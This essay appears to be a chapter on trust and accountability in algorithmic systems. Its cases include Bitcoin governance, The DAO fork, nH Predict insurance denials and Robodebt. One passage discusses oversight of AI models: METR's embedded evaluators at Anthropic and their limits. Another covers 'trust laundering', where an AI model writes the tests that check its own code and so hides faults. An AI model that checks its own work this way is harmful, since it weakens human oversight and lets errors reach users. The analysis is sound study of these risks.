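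Bitcoin users, unusually, chose the algorithm they rely on. They keep a public record of every payment, called the blockchain, on many computers. Miners check new payments and bundle them into blocks, about one every ten minutes, and earn new coins for doing so. Each block contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old payment unnoticed. If two versions of the record appear, the software follows the longer one. The code also caps the number of coins at 21 million, which appeals to people who distrust governments that can print money.

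Lustig and Nardi posted a survey on two Bitcoin forums in October 2013, received 510 responses, and interviewed 22 of the respondents the following spring. Most preferred the algorithm to banks and governments. One man had worked in a bank for years and thought banks didn't act in people's interests. Another, an American in China, used Bitcoin to get round limits on sending money home.

Bitcoin users also relied a great deal on people. Most interviewees spent two or three hours a day reading about Bitcoin or talking to other users, partly to learn whom to believe. They couldn't use the algorithm to judge whether a seller was honest or whether to install an update. In February 2014 MtGox, an exchange that had handled 70 per cent of all Bitcoin transactions the year before, shut down, and its owners said that coins worth 480 million dollars had gone missing. Customers had handed their coins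 to the company, so they were exposed to its failure even though the blockchain still worked.

In 2013 Bitcoin users had to overrule the algorithm. Most miners had installed version 0.8 of the software, while most other users kept version 0.7. Then a block appeared that 0.8 accepted and 0.7 rejected, so the two groups were keeping different records of who owned what. The operators of the mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, agreed in an online chat to go back to 0.7. The 0.7 record then became the longer one, and everyone's software followed it. Bitcoin users call using a majority of the computing power to manipulate the record a "51 per cent attack", but the community considered this one legitimate.

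The respondents were volunteers from enthusiasts' forums. About 96 per cent were men and about 60 per cent called themselves libertarians, so we can learn little from them about ordinary users. Someone without three hours a day to spare probably relies even more on other people's judgement.

### Trust and confidence

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence helps to explain what these users were doing. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) bases its account of Bitcoin on this distinction. Someone who buys a used car instead of a new one trusts the seller, because she has considered an alternative and knowingly accepted the risk that the seller will cheat her. If the car breaks down, she partly blames herself.

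Confidence involves no such choice. *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025) gives the example of people using a cash machine, who expect the right sum to leave their account because it always has. They aren't trusting any particular banker, and the possibility of an error may not cross their minds. If an error occurs, they blame the bank's systems. The English courts' presumption that computers work properly makes this kind of confidence a rule of evidence.

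Trust can turn into reliance that no longer feels like a choice. In her first week, a caseworker trusts the score in the sense that she wonders whether to rely on it, checks a few files, and decides to take the risk. After six months without an obvious mistake, she no longer wonders. When a wrongful refusal comes to light, she is surprised that anyone asks her about it, since she can't remember having made a choice. She still depends on the company behind the score as much as she did in her first week, but she no longer notices it.

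### The displacement claim

De Filippi and colleagues reject the popular description of blockchains as "trustless". They think that the technology produces confidence, and that this confidence rests on trust in people whom the description leaves out. Their argument comes to this:

1. A public record and fixed rules let strangers deal with each other without trusting each other or a bank.
2. People write the rules, run the computers that apply them, and change them when something goes wrong.
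3. Some of these people have enough influence to turn the system against its other users.
4. Most users didn't choose them and can't easily follow what they do.

Therefore users still need trust, but in different people.

They accept the first step, and the 2013 repair illustrates the second. Their evidence for the third is that influence over Bitcoin is concentrated. In September 2019, three mining pools had nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power. A few core developers decide which changes go into the software, and large exchanges, large coin holders and regulators also have some say.

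The developers' influence is the easiest to overlook because their work appears purely technical. De Filippi and colleagues borrow a comparison with a plumber. A customer may be confident that the plumber can mend her pipes, but she needs a good deal of trust to leave her child with him. A Bitcoin holder is in a similar position when the developers she relied on to write sound code make a decision that changes the value of her money.

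De Filippi and colleagues treat trust as a chosen risk, so by their definition a person who has never heard of the developers can't be trusting them. They accept that the ordinary user may have confidence rather than trust. It is more accurate to say that her vulnerability has moved, and that she may not know where. This seems worse than trusting a bank, because she at least knew the bank's name.

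It is also unclear what developers owe the people who rely on their software. Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, said that thieves had taken coins then worth about £3 billion from his company, Tulip Trading. The company sued Bitcoin's core developers in England, arguing that they had a duty to write a patch that would restore its access to the coins. The High Court thought that owners couldn't realistically be said to have entrusted their property to a changing and unidentified group of programmers. The Court of Appeal held that such a duty was possible, since only the developers could repair the software. De Filippi and colleagues (2025) use the case to show how hard it is to find anyone liable when no company runs the system.

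They also place blockchains in a longer history. Strangers on the early web had no reason to trust each other, so companies such as Facebook began policing their own platforms, and users then found that they had to trust Facebook.

### The theft from The DAO

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, had to decide in public who was in charge. One of its programs was The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund whose code was supposed to replace managers.

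A thief exploited the fact that The DAO's program sent investors their money before recording the payment. If it owed an investor 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, it sent the 10 ether and then updated its record. The thief's own program responded to each payment by requesting the money again before the record changed, so The DAO kept sending another 10. Every step followed the code as its authors had written it, and no one had the authority to return the money. Friendly hackers tried to get it out by similar means, with partial success.

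The remedy was a "hard fork", a change to the rules that splits the blockchain unless everyone adopts it. The new software would move about 12 million ether from the thief's and rescuers' contracts into one that let investors reclaim their money.

Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. The developers would let an online poll called Carbonvote determine whether Geth, their version of the Ethereum software, supported the fork by default. Carbonvote weighted votes by ether, so a holder of 1,000 ether had as much say as 1,000 people with one each. Investors who hoped to get their money back could also vote. Over 85 per cent of the votes favoured the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022). The poll was due to close 26,000 blocks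 before the fork, or about four days at Ethereum's speed then. Anyone who learned from Wilcke's post that the poll would set Geth's default had roughly a day left to vote.

The fork took place on 20 July. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85 per cent of miners had moved to the new version, and that dissenters could keep the old one by changing a setting. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), he committed the Foundation's resources to the new chain. Fortune (2016) reports that the developers had lobbied for the fork, which is hard to reconcile with Wilcke's modesty.

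A small group of developers wrote the change to Ethereum, picked the voting method and set the timetable. Large holders of ether approved it, and miners put it into effect. None of them had to explain themselves to a forum that could question them and impose consequences. But people who objected could keep using the old version, which a bank's customers usually can't do after a decision they dislike. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains, and some of them carried on with the old one as Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference".

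Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, compare the DAO episode to a dispute between the legal theorists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen wanted a legal order in which rules govern everything and no one is subject to another person's will. Schmitt replied that rules presuppose normal conditions, and that in an emergency someone has to step outside the rules and decide what happens next. Reijers and colleagues reject Schmitt's politics, since he embraced Nazism, but think his criticism exposes a weakness in government by code. The DAO's investors found out who was in charge only when something happened that the code hadn't provided for.

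Some designers have tried to include the procedure for changing the code in the code itself, so that nobody has to step outside it. The code then has to define who may vote, and someone can buy the votes. In July 2024, members of Compound, a lending service whose token holders vote on its rules, faced a proposal to send 499,000 of its tokens to a contract that a small group controlled. Many saw it as an attack on the voting system. Other members responded by proposing to give a few key-holders the right to pass any measure, and a compromise eventually cancelled both proposals. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) concludes that such gatekeepers centralise decisions but provide an important check on malicious proposals.

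*Who Really Calls the Shots in Crypto Decision-Making?*, a study from the Complexity Science Hub, examined 872 organisations of this kind. Developers, administrators and project owners held a majority of the votes in 7.54 per cent of them, and had decided at least one proposal on their own in about a fifth. The figures may understate these groups' control, since one person can spread tokens over many accounts.

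### What moving trust can gain

Bitcoin is not "trustless", because it moves trust elsewhere instead of removing it, but it may still be better than relying on a bank. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, whom De Filippi and colleagues quote, describes the change as one from trust in a secret computation, which its owner can alter at will, to "verifiable confidence" in a public one. If he is right, users still rely on something, but they rely on less and can inspect it.

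When people rely on an algorithm, where their trust goes depends on how much has to be right, who can test it, and whether they can get rid of it. A proof kernel, a blockchain's developers and a company's closed model differ widely on all three.

| | What has to be right | Who can test it | What people can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | A small program, and the statement of the theorem | Anyone with the files | Run the proof through a kernel that someone else wrote |
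| Blockchain developers | A large body of code, and the conduct of the few who control changes and the main miners | Anyone able to read the code, though nobody can test how people will behave in an emergency | Sell, or stay on the old version |
| Closed model | The company's data, staff, tests and motives | The company and those it admits | A client can cancel the contract, but the people it scores cannot |

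Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, is an almost perfect example of Szabo's point. A mathematician who accepts a result because Lean accepted it relies on a program that others have examined and can replace, instead of trusting the author. She also depends on whoever wrote the formal statement, as the Yang–Mills committee discovered, but that is a smaller worry than trusting a thousand pages of argument.

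Trust in the developers is harder to avoid. Anyone could read The DAO's code, but investors put in their money before an attacker exploited a flaw they had not understood. De Filippi and colleagues note that even a perfectly transparent system may be too complex for a person to analyse, so people end up trusting those who say they have analysed it. Users can leave, but their currency is worth little if shops, exchanges and programmers have all chosen a different version.

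The cleaner is much worse off than the mathematician or the Bitcoin user. He can't read the model or test it, and there is no other benefits office in the city. A check reduces what people have to trust only for the question it answers. If the office gave him a cryptographic proof that it had applied the rule it sealed in March, he would not have to take its word for which rule it used, but he would depend just as much on the people who wrote the rule.

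It also matters whether the check is independent of what it checks. The shopper's scales are useful because the grocer didn't supply them.

### Trust laundering

Programmers are especially likely to lose track of where they have placed their trust. Suppose a programmer starts using an AI model to write code and reads every line because she doesn't trust it. The tests she runs on each change keep finding the errors she would have found, so after a while she reads only the changes that fail. Later the model writes the tests as well. If you ask her now, she still says she doesn't trust the model and relies on the tests, even though the model writes them.

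"Trust laundering" is a good name for this. Money launderers pass money through a business to hide where it came from. Similarly, the programmer relies on the model, but her test pipeline makes it look as if she relies on something else.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 code changes, and 50 contain a fault. A colleague's tests catch 40 of the faults and miss 10. Suppose also that half of the faults came from misreading what the program was supposed to do. If the model writes the tests instead, they will repeat the misreading and miss all 25 of those faults. If they catch 20 of the other 25, 30 faults get through instead of 10. But the programmer sees only the test failures, which have fallen from 40 to 20, and she may well conclude that the model is getting better.

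These numbers are invented, but the danger is real. In Philipp's project, the tests that AI agents had written for one program missed 15 of the 18 faults deliberately introduced into it.

Programmers can reasonably rely on a compiler, the program that translates source code for the processor, usually without reading the machine code it produces, because other people wrote it and a great many users would notice if it went wrong. A test suite that an AI model has just written to check its own code has neither advantage. A programmer can restore some independence by writing the tests for the most important requirements herself, or by deliberately adding faults to see whether the automated checks catch them.

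The city can likewise make trust in a company look like trust in independent evidence. If the company that built the benefits model also chose the cases for last year's trial, a manager who says "we rely on the trial, not on the company" is still relying on the company to have chosen those cases fairly.

### Inspectors inside the companies

The companies that make the most capable AI models know far more about them than anyone outside, and the public mostly has to take their word about the risks. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks,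 incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

Anthropic can require METR to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and some details of how the models are built. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic requires evaluators at METR's level to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. So far, only METR has these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrower reviews and need permission to publish the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

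According to UA.News, OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and both companies have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, as have Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. How much the public learns will depend on the terms. A company that could remove anything it considered confidential could hide much more than Anthropic's list allows.

Letting inspectors in moves trust from the company to the inspectors, which is mostly a gain. Someone who doubts Anthropic's account of its own models can now compare it with the account of people who have seen the internal evidence and own no part of the company. A published objection to a redaction at least shows readers that something is missing.

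Readers can't rerun METR's work as they can a Lean proof, so they have to trust its competence and candour. No other evaluator has the same access to Anthropic, so they have to rely on METR alone. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Others quoted in the article were delighted, and Krell himself said he would rather have the arrangement than not. His complaint is about the size of the team, which Anthropic could remedy by admitting more people.

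Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, write their terms or dismiss them if it dislikes their findings, and a regulator can order it to change its conduct. Anthropic invited METR, whose main power is to publish. An evaluator that needs access to do its work also risks losing that access if it offends the company, even if no money changes hands. If METR reports that a model is unsafe and Anthropic releases it anyway, readers will know that the two disagree, but neither they nor METR can make Anthropic justify its decision.

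## How accountability gets lost on the way

The cleaner's tribunal, unlike METR, can question the organisation before it and overturn its decision. Step 4 of the argument from checking, that a forum can make the reviewer or her institution answer for what passes review, depends on a body with such powers.

Suppose the tribunal finds the refusal was wrong and asks how it happened. The caseworker replies that she had two minutes for the file and a score of 74. Her manager relied on last year's trial. The company says it sells scores and has never refused anybody's rent support. The councillors approved a budget on their officials' advice. All of this may be true. The cleaner gets his money, but nobody has answered for the refusal, and the office continues to work as before.

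### Where it ends up

Philosophers and other writers have named five ways accountability can fail like this. They overlap in practice and are easiest to tell apart by where the accountability ends up.

In a responsibility gap, nobody is accountable. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article on machines that keep learning while in use. Normally a manufacturer is responsible if a machine doesn't work as its manual describes, and an operator is responsible for using it in ways the manual doesn't describe. Matthias argued that nobody can predict or control a learning machine well enough for either rule to be fair. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make such choices, the commander didn't order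 this one, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the killing.

When many people contribute to a harm, each of them may feel too little responsibility for anyone to be accountable. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in writing about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, and its manufacturer had left out safety hardware and was slow to investigate complaints. Several people had done something wrong, but no single person's mistake explained the injuries.

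In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who described the idea in a 2019 article, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The driver was at fault because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job in which she sat alone for hours watching a car drive itself, and investigators criticised its supervision of the drivers.

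The economist Dan Davies coined the term "accountability sink" for a procedure that absorbs complaints. If an airline cancels your flight, you can complain to the person at the desk, who didn't make the rule and can't change it. Whoever made the rule doesn't hear you. Davies considers this broken connection the essential feature, because an organisation that gets no feedback from the people it harms can't learn from them.

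Agency laundering concerns someone who does have the power to decide and uses a process to avoid being asked about it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define it by five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A person is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She makes sure that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, helps to cause what happens there.
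3. She presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or relevant.
4. This obscures how far she herself causes what happens.
5. As a result, she doesn't properly account for it.

The main example is a head of department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee of people she knows agree with her, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. If she instead set up an ordinary committee because she believed in shared decisions, she would not be laundering anything, even if she knew it would probably vote the same way, because she would have explained all she needed to.

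Rubel and colleagues make a similar distinction between Uber's messages to its drivers. A message telling a driver that she is close to her goal of 50 dollars is a nudge, but an open one. Messages about likely "surge" prices are laundering, in their view, because Uber defines surges itself but presents them as facts about the market.

| Failure | Where accountability ends up | In the cleaner's case |
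|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | With nobody | Everyone took proper care, and the model failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed |
| Many hands | In small shares, with many people | The engineer, the manager and the caseworker each made a minor mistake |
| Moral crumple zone | With the nearest operator | The city disciplines the caseworker and keeps the model |
| Accountability sink | In a procedure | Every letter he writes gets the reply that the cut-off is 70 |
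| Agency laundering | Away from the person who decided | The council wanted fewer claimants, picked a model that would refuse many, and calls it neutral |

A responsibility gap is the only one of these cases in which nobody deserves blame. In the others, somebody ought to answer and doesn't, or answers for more than their share, so a tribunal that keeps asking could find out who should answer and for how much.

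### A prediction in a nursing home

An American dispute over nursing-home care shows how several of these failures can occur together. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers them for a fixed payment per member. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare would, but it keeps more of the payment if members use less care. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,900 for 30 days of home visits.

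naviHealth, a company that manages such care for insurers, uses a program called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. They describe a case manager entering the details of a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, including how much help he needed to reach the toilet and whether he could read a newspaper. Within minutes the program had compared him with a database of six million earlier patients and predicted a stay of 17 days.

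The program predicts how long a patient will stay from how long similar patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that people also leave because they can't pay or because their insurance is poor. A prediction can therefore be accurate and still repeat cuts that insurers made in the past. Under Medicare's rule, coverage depends on whether the individual patient, among other things, needs daily skilled care that is in practice available only in such a facility.

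Case managers, usually nurses or therapists, follow the patient from there. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that these employees may approve more days but may not refuse them, which only a doctor can do. Staff targets worked against this apparent safeguard. In 2022, according to the documents Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the program had predicted. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent.

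The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the program gave ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for 101 days in all. If one caught pneumonia and needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to give up nine days between them.

Better predictions would not have removed this pressure. Suppose the predictions were right on average, and individual stays typically differed from them by eight days. For a caseload of 27 patients with an average prediction of 17 days, chance alone would shift the average stay by about a day and a half, or 9 per cent. A case manager who never allowed an unnecessary day would still miss a 1 per cent target almost half the time.

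The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence of how managers enforced it is testimony, mostly from former employees. One of them, Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Others said they risked discipline if they missed the target. naviHealth replied that it never applied the target to an individual patient's care, that the target was one of several measures, and that when employees missed it, supervisors only looked more closely at the reasons.

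### The doctor who decides

UnitedHealth's main answer to its critics is that doctors make the decisions. Its lawyers write that about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, review every case that might end in a denial. The lawyers say these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

The company has about 1,500 case managers working on continuing stays. If each had 27 patients, as one did in 2023, there would be about 330 patients for every medical director. Doctors see only the cases that case managers refer, so their real workload is smaller, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later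 told the reporters that the company had not known of this complaint and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.

In at least one case a doctor did cite the prediction. The program predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in judging that she no longer met the criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer, so the case is weaker evidence about UnitedHealth's own patients.

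UnitedHealth's own account implies that nH Predict has some influence even if no doctor ever looks at its number. The company's lawyers accept that the program helps case managers choose when to review a patient, though the case managers make the final choice. At each review, the case manager either authorises more days of coverage or refers the patient to a doctor, who may end it. The program therefore affects which patients doctors assess, and when, even if the doctors judge each case independently. Its influence is greater if those doctors also tend to accept what a file suggests, as reviewers often do.

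Patients' families looking for someone to question found several companies involved. Walter's insurer had hired naviHealth to manage her care and declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law. Gloria Bent's husband had undergone brain surgery, and naviHealth called her with his discharge date. She had never heard of the firm, and their policy was with UnitedHealthcare. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that the doctors made the final decision.

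### Appeals that succeed and change little

Patients can ask an outside contractor to review a decision to end their cover. Bent won two such appeals. A third denial came within days of the second win, and she lost that appeal. Her husband went home with a fever and was in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

According to one former case manager, a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start its review again. She said another denial almost always followed. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that repeated denials can have good reasons, for example when someone has since installed a wheelchair ramp at the patient's home, and that it sometimes disagrees with the contractor.

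Supervisors followed the appeals closely. They presented figures on how many days appeals had added to patients' stays, and Lynch said that hers told her she had too many. The feedback reached the company, which seems to have treated it partly as a fault in its staff's work. Davies's sink usually keeps complaints from reaching anyone with power, but here, if the former employees are right, managers heard the complaints and responded by putting pressure on staff.

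The best official figures cover requests for admission to a nursing facility, an earlier decision than the one that cut off Walter and Bent. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines June 2024 requests to 19 insurers. Of every 1,000 requests, the insurers refused 120. Patients and their doctors appealed about 22 of those refusals and left the other 98 uncontested. The insurers reversed all but one of the appealed refusals. For appealed refusals by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97 per cent. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own appealed refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

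A reversed decision was not necessarily careless, since a hospital may send better documents the second time, or an insurer may give way to avoid an outside review. Appealed decisions are not a random sample either, so the 95 per cent reversal rate can't be applied to the 98 per cent that nobody contested. Still, a company that reverses nearly every contested decision has no obvious reason to assume that the rest were right. The inspector general asked the agency that runs Medicare to address whatever in the first review was causing so many reversals, and the agency did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation.

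Insurers' representatives dispute this account. In MedCity News (2026), the head of the Better Medicare Alliance points out that the data are from 2024 and says that health plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior approval requirements. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, however, 95 per cent of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 still have a plan that requires approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility.

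The Senate staff found from UnitedHealthcare's own data that the company refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to such facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The data don't show that nH Predict caused the increase, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the program never decided admissions. A spokesperson also said the staff had mischaracterised its clinical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

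### What the Lokken case can decide

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reported that his family then paid roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In November 2023 his estate and that of another patient sued in Minnesota on behalf of everyone in the same position. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealing.

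Both numbers are allegations. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the 90 per cent is the share of denials overturned when patients challenged them, so it can't be a model's error rate. The inspector general reported an appeal rate of 18 per cent, ninety times the alleged 0.2 per cent, though the 18 per cent concerns admissions.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs may try to prove that a program decided them instead.

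This lets the patients bring their case to court but limits what the court can decide. It will not rule on whether Lokken needed more care, because that question falls under federal law. If a doctor glanced at a file and denied care, UnitedHealth can argue that it kept its promise. The plaintiffs' best chance is to show that the doctors' decisions were a formality, so the case is a dispute about whether human reviewers actually examined the files.

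In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. It must also hand over the records of its internal AI review board, and records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data and rules, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The question of whether the program decides anyone's cover is still open. In September she gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). By autumn no court had decided whether the case could go ahead for a whole class of patients.

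Identifiable managers chose the targets, so none of this needs a responsibility gap to explain it. It is harder to say whether UnitedHealth laundered its agency. A naviHealth training document gave case managers a response to use when a nurse considered it unsafe for a patient to leave. They were to say that the projections came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients, and to ask why this patient should be any different. The company says the document was meant to draw out evidence. In court, however, UnitedHealth relies on its doctors and plays down the comparison.

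Rubel and colleagues allow that laundering can happen through a person as well as a program. If the doctors really decide, UnitedHealth resembles the head of department who set up an ordinary committee, but if they only approve outcomes already fixed by the targets, it resembles the head who picked members for how they would vote.

### A formula that anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not rely on a black box. From 2015 the government compared the income people had declared while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Claimants declared their income every fortnight, so the department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. If this was more than they had declared, and they couldn't disprove the figure with payslips that were sometimes years old, the department claimed a debt.

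This scheme would have billed the cleaner for money he didn't owe. Suppose he earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other half he earns nothing, reports this truthfully, and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. The formula spreads his 13,000 dollars over the whole year, so he appears to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100, he appears to have been entitled to only 300 dollars a fortnight. The department therefore bills him for 200 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights he received the benefit, or 2,600 dollars in total.

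Officials had reason to know this was wrong. In 2014 government lawyers had warned that debts calculated from averages might not comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled against the method several times. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at his level. An appeal could have produced a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept the scheme. It didn't concede that such a debt was invalid until November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. By then it had claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people.

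In 2023 a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it recommended that the authorities consider proceedings against certain people. An inquiry by the public service commissioner later found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. So a forum eventually questioned and judged people, about eight years after the scheme began.

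Until then, accountability was lost in familiar ways. Two departments and a series of ministers shared responsibility for the scheme, and ministers said officials had assured them it was lawful. People who objected had to disprove the debt to the same system that had raised it. If they won at the tribunal, their own debt was cancelled, but the scheme kept using the formula.

### How much the black box adds

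Robodebt and nH Predict differ in country, law and purpose, so comparing them can't show how much inscrutability contributes. It does show that a readable formula doesn't protect people when those in charge can ignore objections. The organisations that used these systems each replaced a fact about a person with an average and left that person to show why the average didn't fit, neither of which requires machine learning.

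UnitedHealth's lawyers write that naviHealth's case managers have not used nH Predict in any part of admission reviews since May 2023. If so, the refusals that the inspector general examined in June 2024, 97 per cent of which were overturned on appeal, were made without the program, and removing this opaque tool evidently didn't fix the process. naviHealth also refused more requests than the insurers that handled them in-house (14 per cent against 11).

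Much of the opacity around nH Predict was also ordinary secrecy. Christine Huberty, a lawyer for patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the program's report only after filing a legal complaint. A hospital employee who asked for explanations was told they were proprietary. naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not always the report itself. Disclosure could settle that dispute without anyone having to explain the model.

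But Robodebt's simplicity did help its victims prove the error. By early 2017 journalists and welfare groups could demonstrate it with a pocket calculator, and once a case reached the Federal Court the government had no defence. Nearly three years after they sued, the Lokken plaintiffs were still collecting documents about how the program in their case works and preparing expert evidence. Some of that delay comes from arguments about Medicare law that any insurer could have raised, but some comes from having to prove what the program does.

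Inscrutability probably matters most to agency laundering. The Robodebt formula divided annual income by 26, so anyone who could do the arithmetic could correct a minister who called it neutral. When the council tells the cleaner that its model is neutral, he needs an expert, access to the model and perhaps a court order to contradict that claim. Inscrutability matters much less to the problem of many hands, since a department can split a decision among twenty people whether or not they understand the formula.

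### Doubts about the gap

In both cases somebody knew enough to answer. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that this holds more widely. He says we can hold people responsible by treating an action as a sign of their character, asking for their reasons, or imposing a sanction, and that at least one of these remains possible even with complicated technology. The manager in the benefits office might not deserve blame for the cleaner's score, but she can still explain why she bought the model. Tigard also thinks we can hold a machine responsible in a limited sense, by correcting it or restricting what it does.

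Rubel and colleagues give reasons to resist that last step. On their account, being responsible means that others may fairly ask for your reasons and intentions. If an autopilot brings a ship safely through a storm, we may be impressed, but we don't admire it as we would a captain, and we can't ask it to justify its course. Retraining the city's model may protect the next claimant, but the cleaner still won't know why his claim was refused. The manager's reasons for buying the model don't explain the refusal either.

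They also narrow the gap by holding people responsible for what they could reasonably have found out. An office that never tested its model on people with irregular hours can't plead ignorance of how it treats them. On this view, a true gap opens only after everyone has made a proper effort to learn how the system fails, which is probably rare.

Peter Königs, another philosopher, doesn't deny that gaps may exist, but in a 2022 article he asked those who worry about them to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. One common worry is that people will use machines carelessly if nobody takes the blame. A sceptic can answer that careless use is itself blameworthy, so there is no gap in the cases where deterrence would help. If everyone has taken care, the harm is more like an accident, and we don't usually insist on blaming someone for an accident.

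People harmed by a decision may want more than someone to blame. In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. One concerns blame, and another is the failure of officials to explain themselves to the public, which can persist even when it is clear who is at fault. Many people were to blame for Australia's Robodebt scheme, but for years its victims got no explanation of why the government thought it could bill them. A victim may also need compensation for an accident that was no one's fault.

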